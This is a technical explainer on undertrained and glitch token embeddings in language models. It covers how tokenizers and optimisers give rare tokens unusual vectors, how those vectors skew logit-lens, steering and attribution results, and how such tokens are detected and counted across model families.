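# Undertrained Token Embeddings and the Errors They Cause in Steering and Attribution

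## Tokens, embeddings and the methods that depend on them

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, symbols or a few bytes. Each token has its own number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. For each token, the model also stores at least one embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token in the model's calculations and is adjusted during training. An undertrained token is in the vocabulary but appeared rarely in the training text, so its embedding reflects its starting values and side effects of training more than how the token is used in language. Some undertrained tokens, called glitch tokens, cause a model to behave incorrectly when they appear in a prompt. Researchers first encountered them while working on automated prompt search.

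Undertrained token embeddings can cause errors in interpretability research as well as break occasional prompts. Researchers who study what happens inside a model use its embeddings to label internal states, change behaviour, trace an output back to its causes and search for inputs. An embedding with an unusual length or direction can put a meaningless token into any of these results. Researchers have directly measured the resulting errors for only some of these methods.

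### From text to probability

A toy model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, " hot", " tea" and " xqz", each with a vector of two entries. The tokens begin with a space because many tokenizers attach the space to the word that follows it. Real models are much larger. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 50,257 tokens and vectors of 1,600 entries.

The tokenizer, a program separate from the model, turns the text " hot" into its number, say 0. The model uses that number to look up row 0 of its embedding matrix, which has one row per token. This row is the input embedding of " hot", and in the toy model it is (0, 1). The *Transformers* chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook describes the lookup equivalently as multiplying the matrix by a vector that is 1 in the token's place and 0 elsewhere.

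The residual stream is a vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Its first value is the input embedding. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. If the embedding is (0, 1) and the layers together add (7, 0), the final state is (7, 1).

Next comes the final normalisation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector $h$ with $d$ entries to a standard length:

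$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

Here $\|h\|$ is the norm, or length, of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of (7, 1) is about 7.07, so the normalised state is (1.4, 0.2). Models also learn a gain for each entry at this step, which the toy model leaves out.

The model now takes the dot product of the normalised state and each token's output embedding, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives the token's logit, its score as the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

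| Token | Output embedding | Norm | Logit | Cosine with the state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " hot" | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 10% |
| " tea" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 32% |
| " xqz" | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 58% |

The cosine in the fifth column is the dot product divided by the norms of both vectors. It measures only direction, and ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for opposite vectors. By this measure, " tea" matches the state almost perfectly and " xqz" only moderately well, but " xqz" has the highest logit because its vector is twice as long. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Embeddings* gives this preference for long vectors as the standard objection to using the raw dot product to measure similarity. If the vector for " xqz" were shortened to length 1 without changing its direction, its logit would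 fall to 1.0 and " tea" would lead with 51%.

The final normalisation does not remove the effect of output embedding length on the logits. It rescales the state, which multiplies all three logits by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A long embedding can also put a token at the bottom of the ranking. For the opposite state, (−7, −1), the logit of " xqz" is −2.0 and it comes last. Tokens with long embeddings therefore tend to appear at one end of a ranking or the other, and some studies report both ends. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, reports the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for each direction it examines.

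The toy numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. In a real model, training penalises a high probability for a token that does not come next, so a nonsense token should rarely score highest at the model's actual output. But that penalty applies only to the final states that occur in training. When a researcher compares the same output embeddings with some other vector, taken from a middle layer or from a difference between two averages, the penalty does not directly prevent a nonsense token from scoring highest.

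### One matrix or two

The toy model used the row (0, 1) both to represent " hot" in the input and to score it as a possible output. It has tied embeddings, meaning that one matrix supplies both the input and output embeddings. An untied model has a separate unembedding matrix, whose rows are the output embeddings.

Tying is no longer the more common choice among large recent models, although Jurafsky and Martin present it that way. GPT-2 and Google's Gemma tie their embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that still do, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 among the models that do not. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the models up to 4 billion parameters tie, and those from 8 billion up do not. The reason is mostly that tying saves a larger share of the parameters in a small model. The embedding and unembedding matrices hold 73% of all parameters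 in Pythia-70M, which is untied, but only 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

A tied matrix serves as both the input and output embeddings, and the output role dominates. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied releases of OLMo-1B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other before averaging the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. The tied matrix was closer to the untied model's output embeddings (0.72) than to its input embeddings (0.53). In the first 1,000 steps of training their own tied model, about 70% of the training signal to the shared matrix came from the output side.

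They also tried to show that this imbalance causes the resemblance, by multiplying the input side's signal by five. The matrix moved slightly in the expected direction, with its similarity to the untied input embeddings rising from 0.216 to 0.222 and its similarity to the output embeddings falling from 0.384 to 0.369. The evidence for the causal claim is weak, because each setting was run only once and the two OLMo releases differ in training data as well as in tying. The evidence for the resemblance itself is stronger, since it also appeared in a second pair of models, GPT-Neo and Pythia.

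Whether a model ties its input and output embeddings determines whether a defect in an undertrained token's embedding affects both. In a tied model, the two embeddings are the same numbers, so any change training makes to one also changes the other. They can differ in an untied model. Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.01 between the input and output vectors of the untied OLMo-1B, and 0.57 after the best linear map. An unusual vector in one matrix of an untied model is therefore weak evidence about the other, and anyone studying such a model has to specify which matrix they examined.

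### Why a vocabulary contains tokens the model hardly saw

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often using different text for each. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces undertrained tokens to this disconnect.

The usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, begins with single bytes or characters. It finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Because merges depend only on frequency in the sample, a string repeated many times on a few unusual web pages can become a token. It stays in the vocabulary even if the developers leave those pages out of the training text. *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch Token Archaeology* traced several such tokens to the usernames of prolific posters on r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards. The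 best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", number 43453 in GPT-2's vocabulary, which has a count of 0 in the frequency list of *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*.

Merging can also leave intermediate tokens that the tokenizer rarely uses. For example, the procedure had to create " TheNitrome" (number 42089) before " TheNitromeFan" (number 42090). The tokenizer then uses the longer token wherever it fits, so the shorter one appears only where " TheNitrome" isn't followed by "Fan". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports a count of 0 for both tokens, and argues that a fragment is therefore likely to be a glitch token if its number is close to that of the longer token that contains it.

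Counts of this kind are made on a substitute for the training data. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counted how many of 20,610 OpenWebText files contained each GPT-2 token, and found a large overlap between the rarest tokens and the known glitch tokens. OpenWebText is a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI did not release. Reusing a tokenizer adds to the mismatch. GPT-J's developers kept GPT-2's entire tokenizer but trained on a different collection of text, so the vocabulary was fitted to a sample two steps removed from the model's training data.

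### Where interpretability methods touch the embeddings

A vocabulary readout compares an internal vector with the output embeddings and lists the tokens that score highest. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), does this by applying the final normalisation and the output embeddings to an intermediate layer. The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first maps the intermediate vector through its average linear effect on the model's late layers. The output embedding is a plain factor in the result either way. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for the Jacobian-lens logit of a token $w$, which rearranges to

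$$\mathrm{logit}(w) = \frac{1}{r}\; u_w \cdot (\Gamma J h)$$

where $h$ is the internal vector at the chosen layer, $J$ the average linear map from that layer, $\Gamma$ the learned gains, $u_w$ the token's output embedding and $r$ the scale that the final normalisation divides by. The scale is the same for every token. Double $u_w$ and the logit doubles, just as in the toy model.

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. The model applies its output embeddings to the altered state at the final step, and researchers can also build the steering vector itself from output embeddings. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues intervene along the Jacobian lens's per-token directions, each of which is an output embedding carried back to an earlier layer.

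An attribution method divides the credit for one output among the input tokens and internal features. It usually starts from a logit, which is computed using an output embedding, and works back towards the input embeddings. *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* (2025) does a version of this by using gradients to rewrite the model's whole computation on a given input as a linear system.

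An automated prompt search looks for the input tokens that best produce a chosen output. Its candidates are the rows of the input embedding matrix, including those of undertrained tokens unless someone excludes them.

### Two meanings of "high-norm token"

The literature uses "high-norm token" in two senses, and only the first concerns undertrained tokens. In the first sense, it means a token whose stored embedding has a large norm, such as " xqz". This norm depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same in every prompt. In the second sense, it means a text position whose residual stream grows very large while the model runs. This phenomenon is also called massive activations or singular defects.

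In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) followed the second kind through the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. At the first text position, the average norm jumps from 3.49 to 932 within the feed-forward block of layer 2 and stays high until layer 31 cancels it. At the point where the first position's norm jumps, ordinary later positions have an average norm of about 47. The large vectors point in nearly the same direction whatever the text, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between any two.

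Almost any token produces very large activations when it comes first in the prompt. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models in the first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced these activations. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions. They attribute this to the first position being able to attend only to itself. Attention there reduces to a linear map that is the same in every prompt, and this map turns the state towards a direction that an early feed-forward block greatly amplifies. Full stops and other delimiters can produce large activations in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

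Later positions direct much of their attention to the positions with large activations when no other position is more relevant. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these activations act as a built-in bias for attention, and models given explicit bias parameters do not form them. When Wang and colleagues took a trained model and removed the component that triggers the jump in activation size, the model produced random text.

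The two meanings are connected in one case. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the few tokens that did not trigger large activations were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings were undertrained and had stayed close to their starting values.

Large activations at the first position can distort an interpretability result by themselves. In the Llama 2 figures, the first position contributes as much length to an average over positions as twenty ordinary positions whose activations all point the same way. Leaving the first position out of the average fixes this, but it does not correct an undertrained token's row in the embedding matrix.

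## How training gives rare tokens unusual vectors

Training changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the batch. It also computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases, and moves the weights in the opposite direction, with the learning rate setting the size of the move. If a token is missing from the text, these steps don't change its input embedding but still change its output embedding.

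### Input embeddings stay put or shrink

A model uses a row of the input embedding matrix only when that row's token is in the text. If a batch doesn't contain the token, changing the row would not change the loss, so the gradient on the row is exactly zero. A token that never appears in training therefore keeps its random initial input embedding, unless the developers apply weight decay to it.

Weight decay multiplies weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step, which keeps them from growing too large. In AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, that number is $1-\eta_t\lambda$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, give the length of an absent token's vector $e$ after $T$ steps:

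$$\|e^{(T)}\| = \|e^{(0)}\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\eta_t\lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the length of an absent token's input embedding by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, about $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the starting length is left. After a million steps, about $10^{-13}$ is left. The direction doesn't change, because decay scales every entry equally. Absent tokens therefore end up with very short input embeddings that still point in unrelated random directions.

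OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with public training text, fits the formula closely. Liu and colleagues found 251 input rows with norms below $10^{-6}$, and none of those tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text. All but one of the rows had norms between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². To reach those norms, a row of ordinary length would have to be multiplied by about $e^{-26.3}$, and the model's published training schedule predicts a factor between $e^{-26}$ and $e^{-27}$. The sample covers less than 0.01% of the training text, so absence from it isn't enough to establish that the tokens never appeared in training. The narrow range of norms is better evidence, because appearing in training would have moved a token's norm out of that range.

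They also ran a controlled test with four small models, keeping 500 tokens out of the training text. The input rows for those tokens shrank only in the untied model that applied weight decay to its embeddings, and they shrank by the predicted factor.

### Output embeddings are pushed at every step

The output side works differently because softmax compares the correct token with every other token in the vocabulary. Write $h$ for the normalised final state, $u_i$ for the output embedding of token $i$, and $t$ for the correct token. The loss at one text position is

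$$L = -\log p_t = -u_t\cdot h + \log\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot h}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit $u_i\cdot h$ gives $p_i$ from the second term, and a further −1 from the first term if $i$ is the correct token. The logit itself changes with $u_i$ at the rate $h$. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient on row $i$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=t])\,h$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[i=t]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Since training moves against the gradient, the correct token's row moves towards $h$, and each other row moves away from $h$ in proportion to the probability the model gave that row's token.

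In the toy model from the previous section, the state was (1.4, 0.2) and the probabilities were 10% for " hot", 32% for " tea" and 58% for " xqz". If " tea" is correct and the learning rate is 1, the update adds 0.68 times the state to the row for " tea". It subtracts 0.10 times the state from the row for " hot" and 0.58 times the state from the row for " xqz". The row for " xqz" moves from (1.2, 1.6) to about (0.38, 1.48), and its logit for this state falls from 2.0 to 0.83.

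A token that is never correct gets only the pushes. With plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate $\eta$, its row after $T$ steps is

$$u_i^{(T)} = u_i^{(0)} - \eta\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} p_i^{(\tau)}h^{(\tau)}$$

Training pushes the output rows of all tokens that are never correct away from the same sequence of final states. The model gives most of these tokens similar, small probabilities, so the pushes on each row add up to a similar total. They don't largely cancel, because the final states have a substantial average, and the rows drift together in roughly the opposite direction to that average. This shared drift produces the common direction of undertrained tokens. A rare token's row is also occasionally pulled towards a state where the token was correct, which moves it away from the other rows.

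*Fishing for Magikarp* offers the working hypothesis that the model comes to rely on this arrangement, with a constant component in the residual stream, pointing opposite to the common direction, giving all these tokens very negative logits at once. Measurements on GPT-2 fit this hypothesis. The model's final normalisation adds a constant vector to every state, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that longer output embeddings have more negative dot products with that vector. Many of these long embeddings belong to rare tokens, including known glitch tokens.

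### Adam and the dispute over anisotropy

Earlier work on anisotropy had also found common directions in trained vectors. According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, Mu and Viswanath showed in 2018 that trained word vectors share a large average vector and a few dominant directions, which reflect word frequency more than meaning. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar pattern in language models, which they called representation degeneration. According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), they attributed it to unused and rare tokens, which tend to push all the vectors towards one region.

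Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that the embeddings are spread almost evenly around their centre, and that this centre has moved away from the origin. They attributed the move to the pushes derived above and called it the "common enemy effect", because at every position all the incorrect tokens are pushed away from the same state.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, pointed out that this explanation is incomplete. The probabilities add up to 1, so the one pull and the many pushes cancel exactly:

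$$\sum_i (p_i-\mathbb{1}[i=t])\,h = 0$$

In the toy example, 0.68 − 0.10 − 0.58 is zero. Plain gradient descent cannot change the average row, even though individual rows can move a long way.

Most developers instead use Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

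where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured $v$ during training and found that it was roughly proportional to a token's frequency. A token that is 10,000 times rarer than another therefore gets about 100 times the effective learning rate. Adam magnifies the weak pushes on rare rows relative to the updates on frequent ones, so the updates no longer cancel and the average row moves.

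To test this, they built Coupled Adam, which replaces $v$ with its average over the vocabulary so that every token gets the same effective learning rate. In models of 125 to 760 million parameters, the mean of the embedding rows was 63–82% as long as a typical row with ordinary Adam, but only 1–3% as long with Coupled Adam. In models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, the figures were 40–45% and 3–14%. Because the two versions of each model differ only in how they update the embeddings, this is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the shift. They suspect that weight tying causes the rest, but did not test it.

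The argument about Adam concerns the average vector over the whole vocabulary. The rows for tokens that are never the correct next token would also drift together under plain gradient descent, but slowly, because each update is proportional to the token's predicted probability, which is already small and shrinks with further updates. Adam largely removes this slowdown because it divides by the recent size of the gradient. A small but steady gradient can therefore still move a row by almost the full learning rate at each step, until the gradient becomes small compared with $\epsilon$.

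In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021), Yu and colleagues delayed the training of rare tokens until set points in the run and tracked how the embeddings of rare and frequent tokens spread out. They concluded that the gradients on rare embeddings degrade all the embeddings. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk interpret this as a result of Adam's magnification.

Adding the same vector to every output embedding doesn't change a model's predictions. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that subtracting the average row from every output embedding lowers all the logits for a given state by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. It does change the norms of the rows and the cosines between them, so two researchers can measure different norms for the same token's embedding in the same model if only one of them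 centres the matrix first.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* argues instead that the attention mechanism itself tends to produce anisotropy. That paper measures the similarity of hidden states inside the model, whereas Biś and colleagues and the work on Adam concern the stored embeddings. Both accounts could be right. The output-side pushes add up only if the final hidden states share a direction, and attention might be one reason they do, though no experiment described here tests that link.

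In the title of a 2024 paper, Machina and Mercer claim the opposite, that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, they found less anisotropy in large Pythia models than in comparable models and attributed the difference to Pythia's untied embeddings. Anisotropy does vary widely between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared six recent ones and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in the embeddings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as in the next highest. Rare tokens alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that large, since every large vocabulary has them.

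### A direction for token frequency

The average final state also explains why a token's frequency can be read from its output embedding. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, start from the softmax formula and average over many texts. If the vocabulary is large and the logits are not too spread out, the average probability $\alpha_i$ that a model gives to token $i$ is approximately

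$$-\log \alpha_i \approx -\,u_i\cdot\bar h + B$$

where $\bar h$ is the average final state and $B$ is nearly the same for every token. Moving a row along $\bar h$ makes its token more probable everywhere, and moving it the other way makes it less probable. Each tenfold change in probability takes a step of the same size. Undertrained tokens have been pushed far towards the improbable end, so the common direction and the frequency direction are, to this approximation, two ends of one line.

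Cho and colleagues tested the formula by fitting a linear regression from each token's output embedding to the logarithm of its average probability. The fit explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2, 88% in GPT-J and 86% in Pythia-2.8B, but almost none when random vectors replaced the embeddings. In the two untied models, a fit on the input embeddings explained less of the variance, 66% in GPT-J and 81% in Pythia. The derivation does not cover input embeddings, so it can't explain this result. Editing a token's output embedding along the fitted direction changed the token's probability by roughly the intended factor, which supports the view that this direction causally affects the probability.

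Output embeddings encode token frequency early in training. In Pythia, Cho and colleagues could use regression to recover token frequencies in the training text from these embeddings before the model's parameters had clearly begun to settle. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the distances between embeddings line up with frequency rank gradually over the whole run. These results are compatible because a regression needs only one usable direction, while the second method compares the arrangement of the vectors as a whole.

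Tokens that appeared only once or twice tend to fit this line badly. One reason is that on a logarithmic scale, the gap between one appearance and two is as wide as the gap between one million and two million, but a single training example has to produce the first gap. For a token with no appearances, the line would put the row infinitely far away, where a finite training run can't push it. Chance also matters more, because a single appearance pulls the output embedding towards one particular state, which may look nothing like the average. If that appearance came early in training, later pushes have more time to undo the pull.

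The remainder of an embedding's random starting value adds more noise. With common Adam settings, in which $m$ keeps 90% and $v$ keeps 95% of its previous value at each step, one appearance of a token moves each entry of its input embedding by a total of about six times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is 0.0018 per entry. If the entries started with a typical size of 0.02, the embedding has moved by about 9% of its starting length and is still mostly random. This is only an estimate from the update rule, but it agrees with *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, which finds that traces of random initialisation bias the embeddings of rare words.

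### How tying and decay settings change the result

In a tied model, the absent token's row gets no gradient from the input side but still gets all of the gradient from the output side. The row keeps a normal length and takes on the common direction. Because the same row is also the token's input embedding, putting the token in a prompt feeds the model a vector that training shaped almost entirely to make the token an unlikely prediction.

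Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 repositories of open models for input rows with norms below $10^{-6}$, counting only tokens that the tokenizer can produce from text. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied models. The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words, code fragments with unusual line endings, and markers used in chat formats. The survey probably understates how common partial shrinkage is, because a row that had shrunk to 5% of its starting length, as in the worked example, would still be above the threshold.

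Among untied models, the outcome for the input embedding depends on exactly how the developers apply weight decay. *Fishing for Magikarp* compares several cases:

- GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights that the model used in the current step. The input embeddings of absent tokens escape it and keep norms that are low but clearly above zero.
- OLMo v1 uses no weight decay, so its absent tokens keep their starting lengths.
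- OLMo v1.7 does apply decay to its embeddings, and the norms of its untrained tokens are close to zero.

Later models from the same family differed in whether they applied weight decay to embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) notes that developers commonly exempt embeddings, but reports that including them improved performance very slightly and kept the setup simple. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that decay made the embeddings too small. Early normalisation layers divide by the length of their input, so short embeddings can cause large gradients there, and runs with decay had more spikes. The OLMo 2 developers therefore switched off decay for embeddings. According to *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), the official settings exempt only the input matrix, not the output matrix. The developers made these choices for stability and performance, and the effect on absent tokens was a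 by-product.

### Are rare tokens long?

Whether rare tokens have high norms depends on the matrix, the optimiser and how rare the tokens are.

| Model and matrix | Measurement | Rare or absent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B, input | About 3 × 10⁻¹² for nearly all the near-zero rows; 0.11–0.60 for tokens seen in the sample | Extremely short |
| OLMo-1B untied, input, after 10,000 steps | Nearly all between 0.8 and 1.0 | Bunched with the rest |
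| OLMo-1B untied output, and OLMo-1B tied, after 10,000 steps | Norm rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls | Shorter than mid-frequency tokens |
| Untied models with near-zero input rows, output | 92% of the sampled tokens have at least 0.3 times the median norm | Mostly not collapsed |
| GPT-2, tied | Many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens | Often long |
| GPT-2-style models trained with Adam | Correlation of norm with frequency from −0.47 to −0.66 | Longer than frequent tokens |
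| The same models trained with Coupled Adam | Correlation from +0.77 to +0.87 | Shorter than frequent tokens |

The last two rows are the most informative, because changing how the optimiser treats the embeddings was enough to reverse the relationship. Plain gradient descent also gave a positive correlation, of 0.71 to 0.76. This is probably because its updates to the embeddings of rare tokens are proportional to the tokens' tiny probabilities, so those embeddings barely move, whereas Adam keeps moving them in the same direction until they become long.

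The OLMo-1B plots from Lopardo and colleagues seem to contradict this, because norms rise with frequency over most of the range even though the model was trained with ordinary methods. But Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk correlate norms with raw frequency, not its logarithm, so a few very common tokens dominate the result. Those tokens have shorter vectors in OLMo-1B too. A negative correlation can therefore mainly reflect the short vectors of the most common tokens, and it is weak evidence about tokens that the model almost never saw. The OLMo-1B plots also come from early in training, after 20 billion tokens, when the lengths of the input embeddings had hardly changed from their starting values.

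*Fishing for Magikarp* found that the rows of Gemma's tied matrix are all very similar, so a shared component makes up much of every vector, whether its token is common or rare. Subtracting the average row made no consistent difference to how well undertrained tokens could be identified across the models tested, including Gemma.

In untied models trained with weight decay, a very short input embedding is good evidence that a token was missing from training, and much better evidence than a long output embedding. Many rare tokens in GPT-2 have long output embeddings, but in OLMo-1B the longest ones belong to tokens of medium frequency.

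## How undertrained tokens are detected and counted

A short input embedding is a sign of an undertrained token only in some models, so a detector that works across model families needs more than one score. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo check the tokenizer, rank the remaining tokens by a score computed from the model's weights, then prompt the model to see whether it can produce the most suspicious ones. Other researchers have since used different signals and tests, and their counts for a single model can differ by a factor of more than 300.

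### From the vocabulary to a shortlist

The tokenizer check converts each token's number to text and tokenizes that text again. If the result is different, ordinary text cannot produce the token, and Land and Bartolo class it as unreachable. The check doesn't work for tokens that contain only part of a character. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, uses up to four bytes per character, and some tokens hold only one or two of them. Land and Bartolo exclude unreachable and partial-character tokens from later stages because they are unsuitable for automatically built prompts. They list special tokens, such as the marker that begins a document, separately.

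This first stage alone can reveal mistakes. Cohere's Command R models have more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the developers added by hand and that the tokenizer never produces. The weight-based scores indicate that all of them are untrained. But a token that is unreachable now may still have appeared in training. OLMo has over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of them occur in its training data, partly because a later release of the tokenizer software behaved differently.

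For untied models, the second stage ranks tokens by the norm of their input embeddings, with the shortest first. This doesn't work for tied models, where the row of an absent token keeps a normal length but takes on the common direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo choose a set $R$ of tokens that they know to be unused, average their output embeddings, and measure how far each token's output embedding $u_i$ points away from that average:

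$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R} u_j \qquad\qquad C_i = 1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The cosine distance $C_i$ is 1 minus the cosine, so it is 0 for any vector that points the same way as the average, regardless of the vector's length. A small distance suggests that the token is undertrained.

Someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand. Good candidates are placeholders reserved for later use, spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, and the eleven highest byte values, which never occur in UTF-8 text. Land and Bartolo often found that markers they expected from their names to be untrained, such as the one for masked text, had apparently been in the training data. They suspect that code and guides about language models contain these markers as plain text.

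The choice of score made little difference to the number of confirmed tokens in most of the models compared. Five scores each led to between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens in OLMo v1.7, and four scores each led to 49 in GPT-2 Medium. The count varied more in Gemma 2B, from 2,889 to 3,310.

### The repetition test

A ranking has no natural cutoff, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test each one with three prompts. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives 19 identical examples, all using the token in question. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which an assistant begins its answer by repeating the phrase it was asked about. The third simply contains the token over and over. After each prompt, the model generates three more tokens, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the tested token $t$ at each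 step. They confirm the token as undertrained only if

$$\max_{q,\,s}\; p_{q,s}(t) < 0.01$$

where $q$ runs over the three prompts and $s$ over the three steps. The model has nine opportunities to produce the token, and a probability of 1% at any of them is enough to clear it. The prompts use different spacing and quotation marks, so that a token doesn't fail just because the model prefers a version without the leading space.

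This test measures the model's behaviour. A token is confirmed if the model hardly ever produces it, even when the prompt strongly calls for it. The test doesn't measure how often the token appeared in training, how long its embeddings are, or whether it would appear in a vocabulary readout.

To check that the scores reflect training frequency, Land and Bartolo used OLMo v1.7, whose training data is public. All the scores correlated strongly with how often a token appeared in the first pass through the data, over a range of ten orders of magnitude. They then ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as undertrained. Testing only the 993 tokens on the shortlist, 2% of the total, confirmed 175 of the 191, or 92%.

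The embeddings predict behaviour only loosely, since the model could repeat 82% of the shortlisted tokens even though their embeddings were among the most suspicious in the vocabulary. The validation also covers only one model, which is a favourable case because weight decay makes tokens absent from its training data easy to spot by their embedding norms. No comparable check against training counts exists for a model with tied embeddings, such as Gemma.

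### Why some model families have far more

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary, but some models fell well outside that range.

| Model | Confirmed, of tokens tested | Share of vocabulary | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 | 0.02% | Built from the model's own training data |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 175 of 993 | 0.35% | Reused from GPT-NeoX |
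| GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 | 0.13% | GPT-2's own |
| GPT-J 6B | 200 of 999 | 0.40% | Reused from GPT-2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 of 639 | 0.06% | Compact, 32,000 tokens |
| Llama 3 8B | 556 of 2,540 | 0.43% | OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer plus 28,000 tokens |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.6% | OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, extended to over 150,000 |
| Gemma 7B | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% | Large, 256,000 tokens |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 of 5,117 | 1.2% | Same as Gemma 7B |

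The clearest comparisons are between models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's developers built their tokenizer from the Pile, the same text they trained the model on, and only 10 tokens failed. Pythia 6.7B has the same tokenizer and training data, and 14 failed. OLMo uses that tokenizer with different training data, and more than ten times as many failed. Similarly, more tokens failed in the later models that borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer than in GPT-2 itself. The prompts confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" as undertrained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2.

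Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 both extend OpenAI's tokenizer. Qwen's additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text. But borrowing a large vocabulary doesn't always lead to a high count. StableLM2 12B uses a slightly modified version of the same OpenAI tokenizer, and only 138 of the 1,997 tokens tested failed.

Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, and Command R has 306 while the larger Command R+ has 75. The match between tokenizer and data can't explain these differences either. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn to copy a token, or they may have seen more text. Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern, with 32 confirmed tokens in the 70B version and 20 in the 7B version.

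The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because 83% of the shortlisted tokens failed and some tokens outside the shortlist would probably fail too.

Researchers can sometimes trace a token to the document that produced it. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, published the text they used to build their tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found that several very long tokens made of run-together Latin filler text came from one document illustrating long variable names in Java. Tokens related to Swiss German, such as "Ostschwizertütsch", came from a single file of solutions sorted by dialect for a Wordle game.

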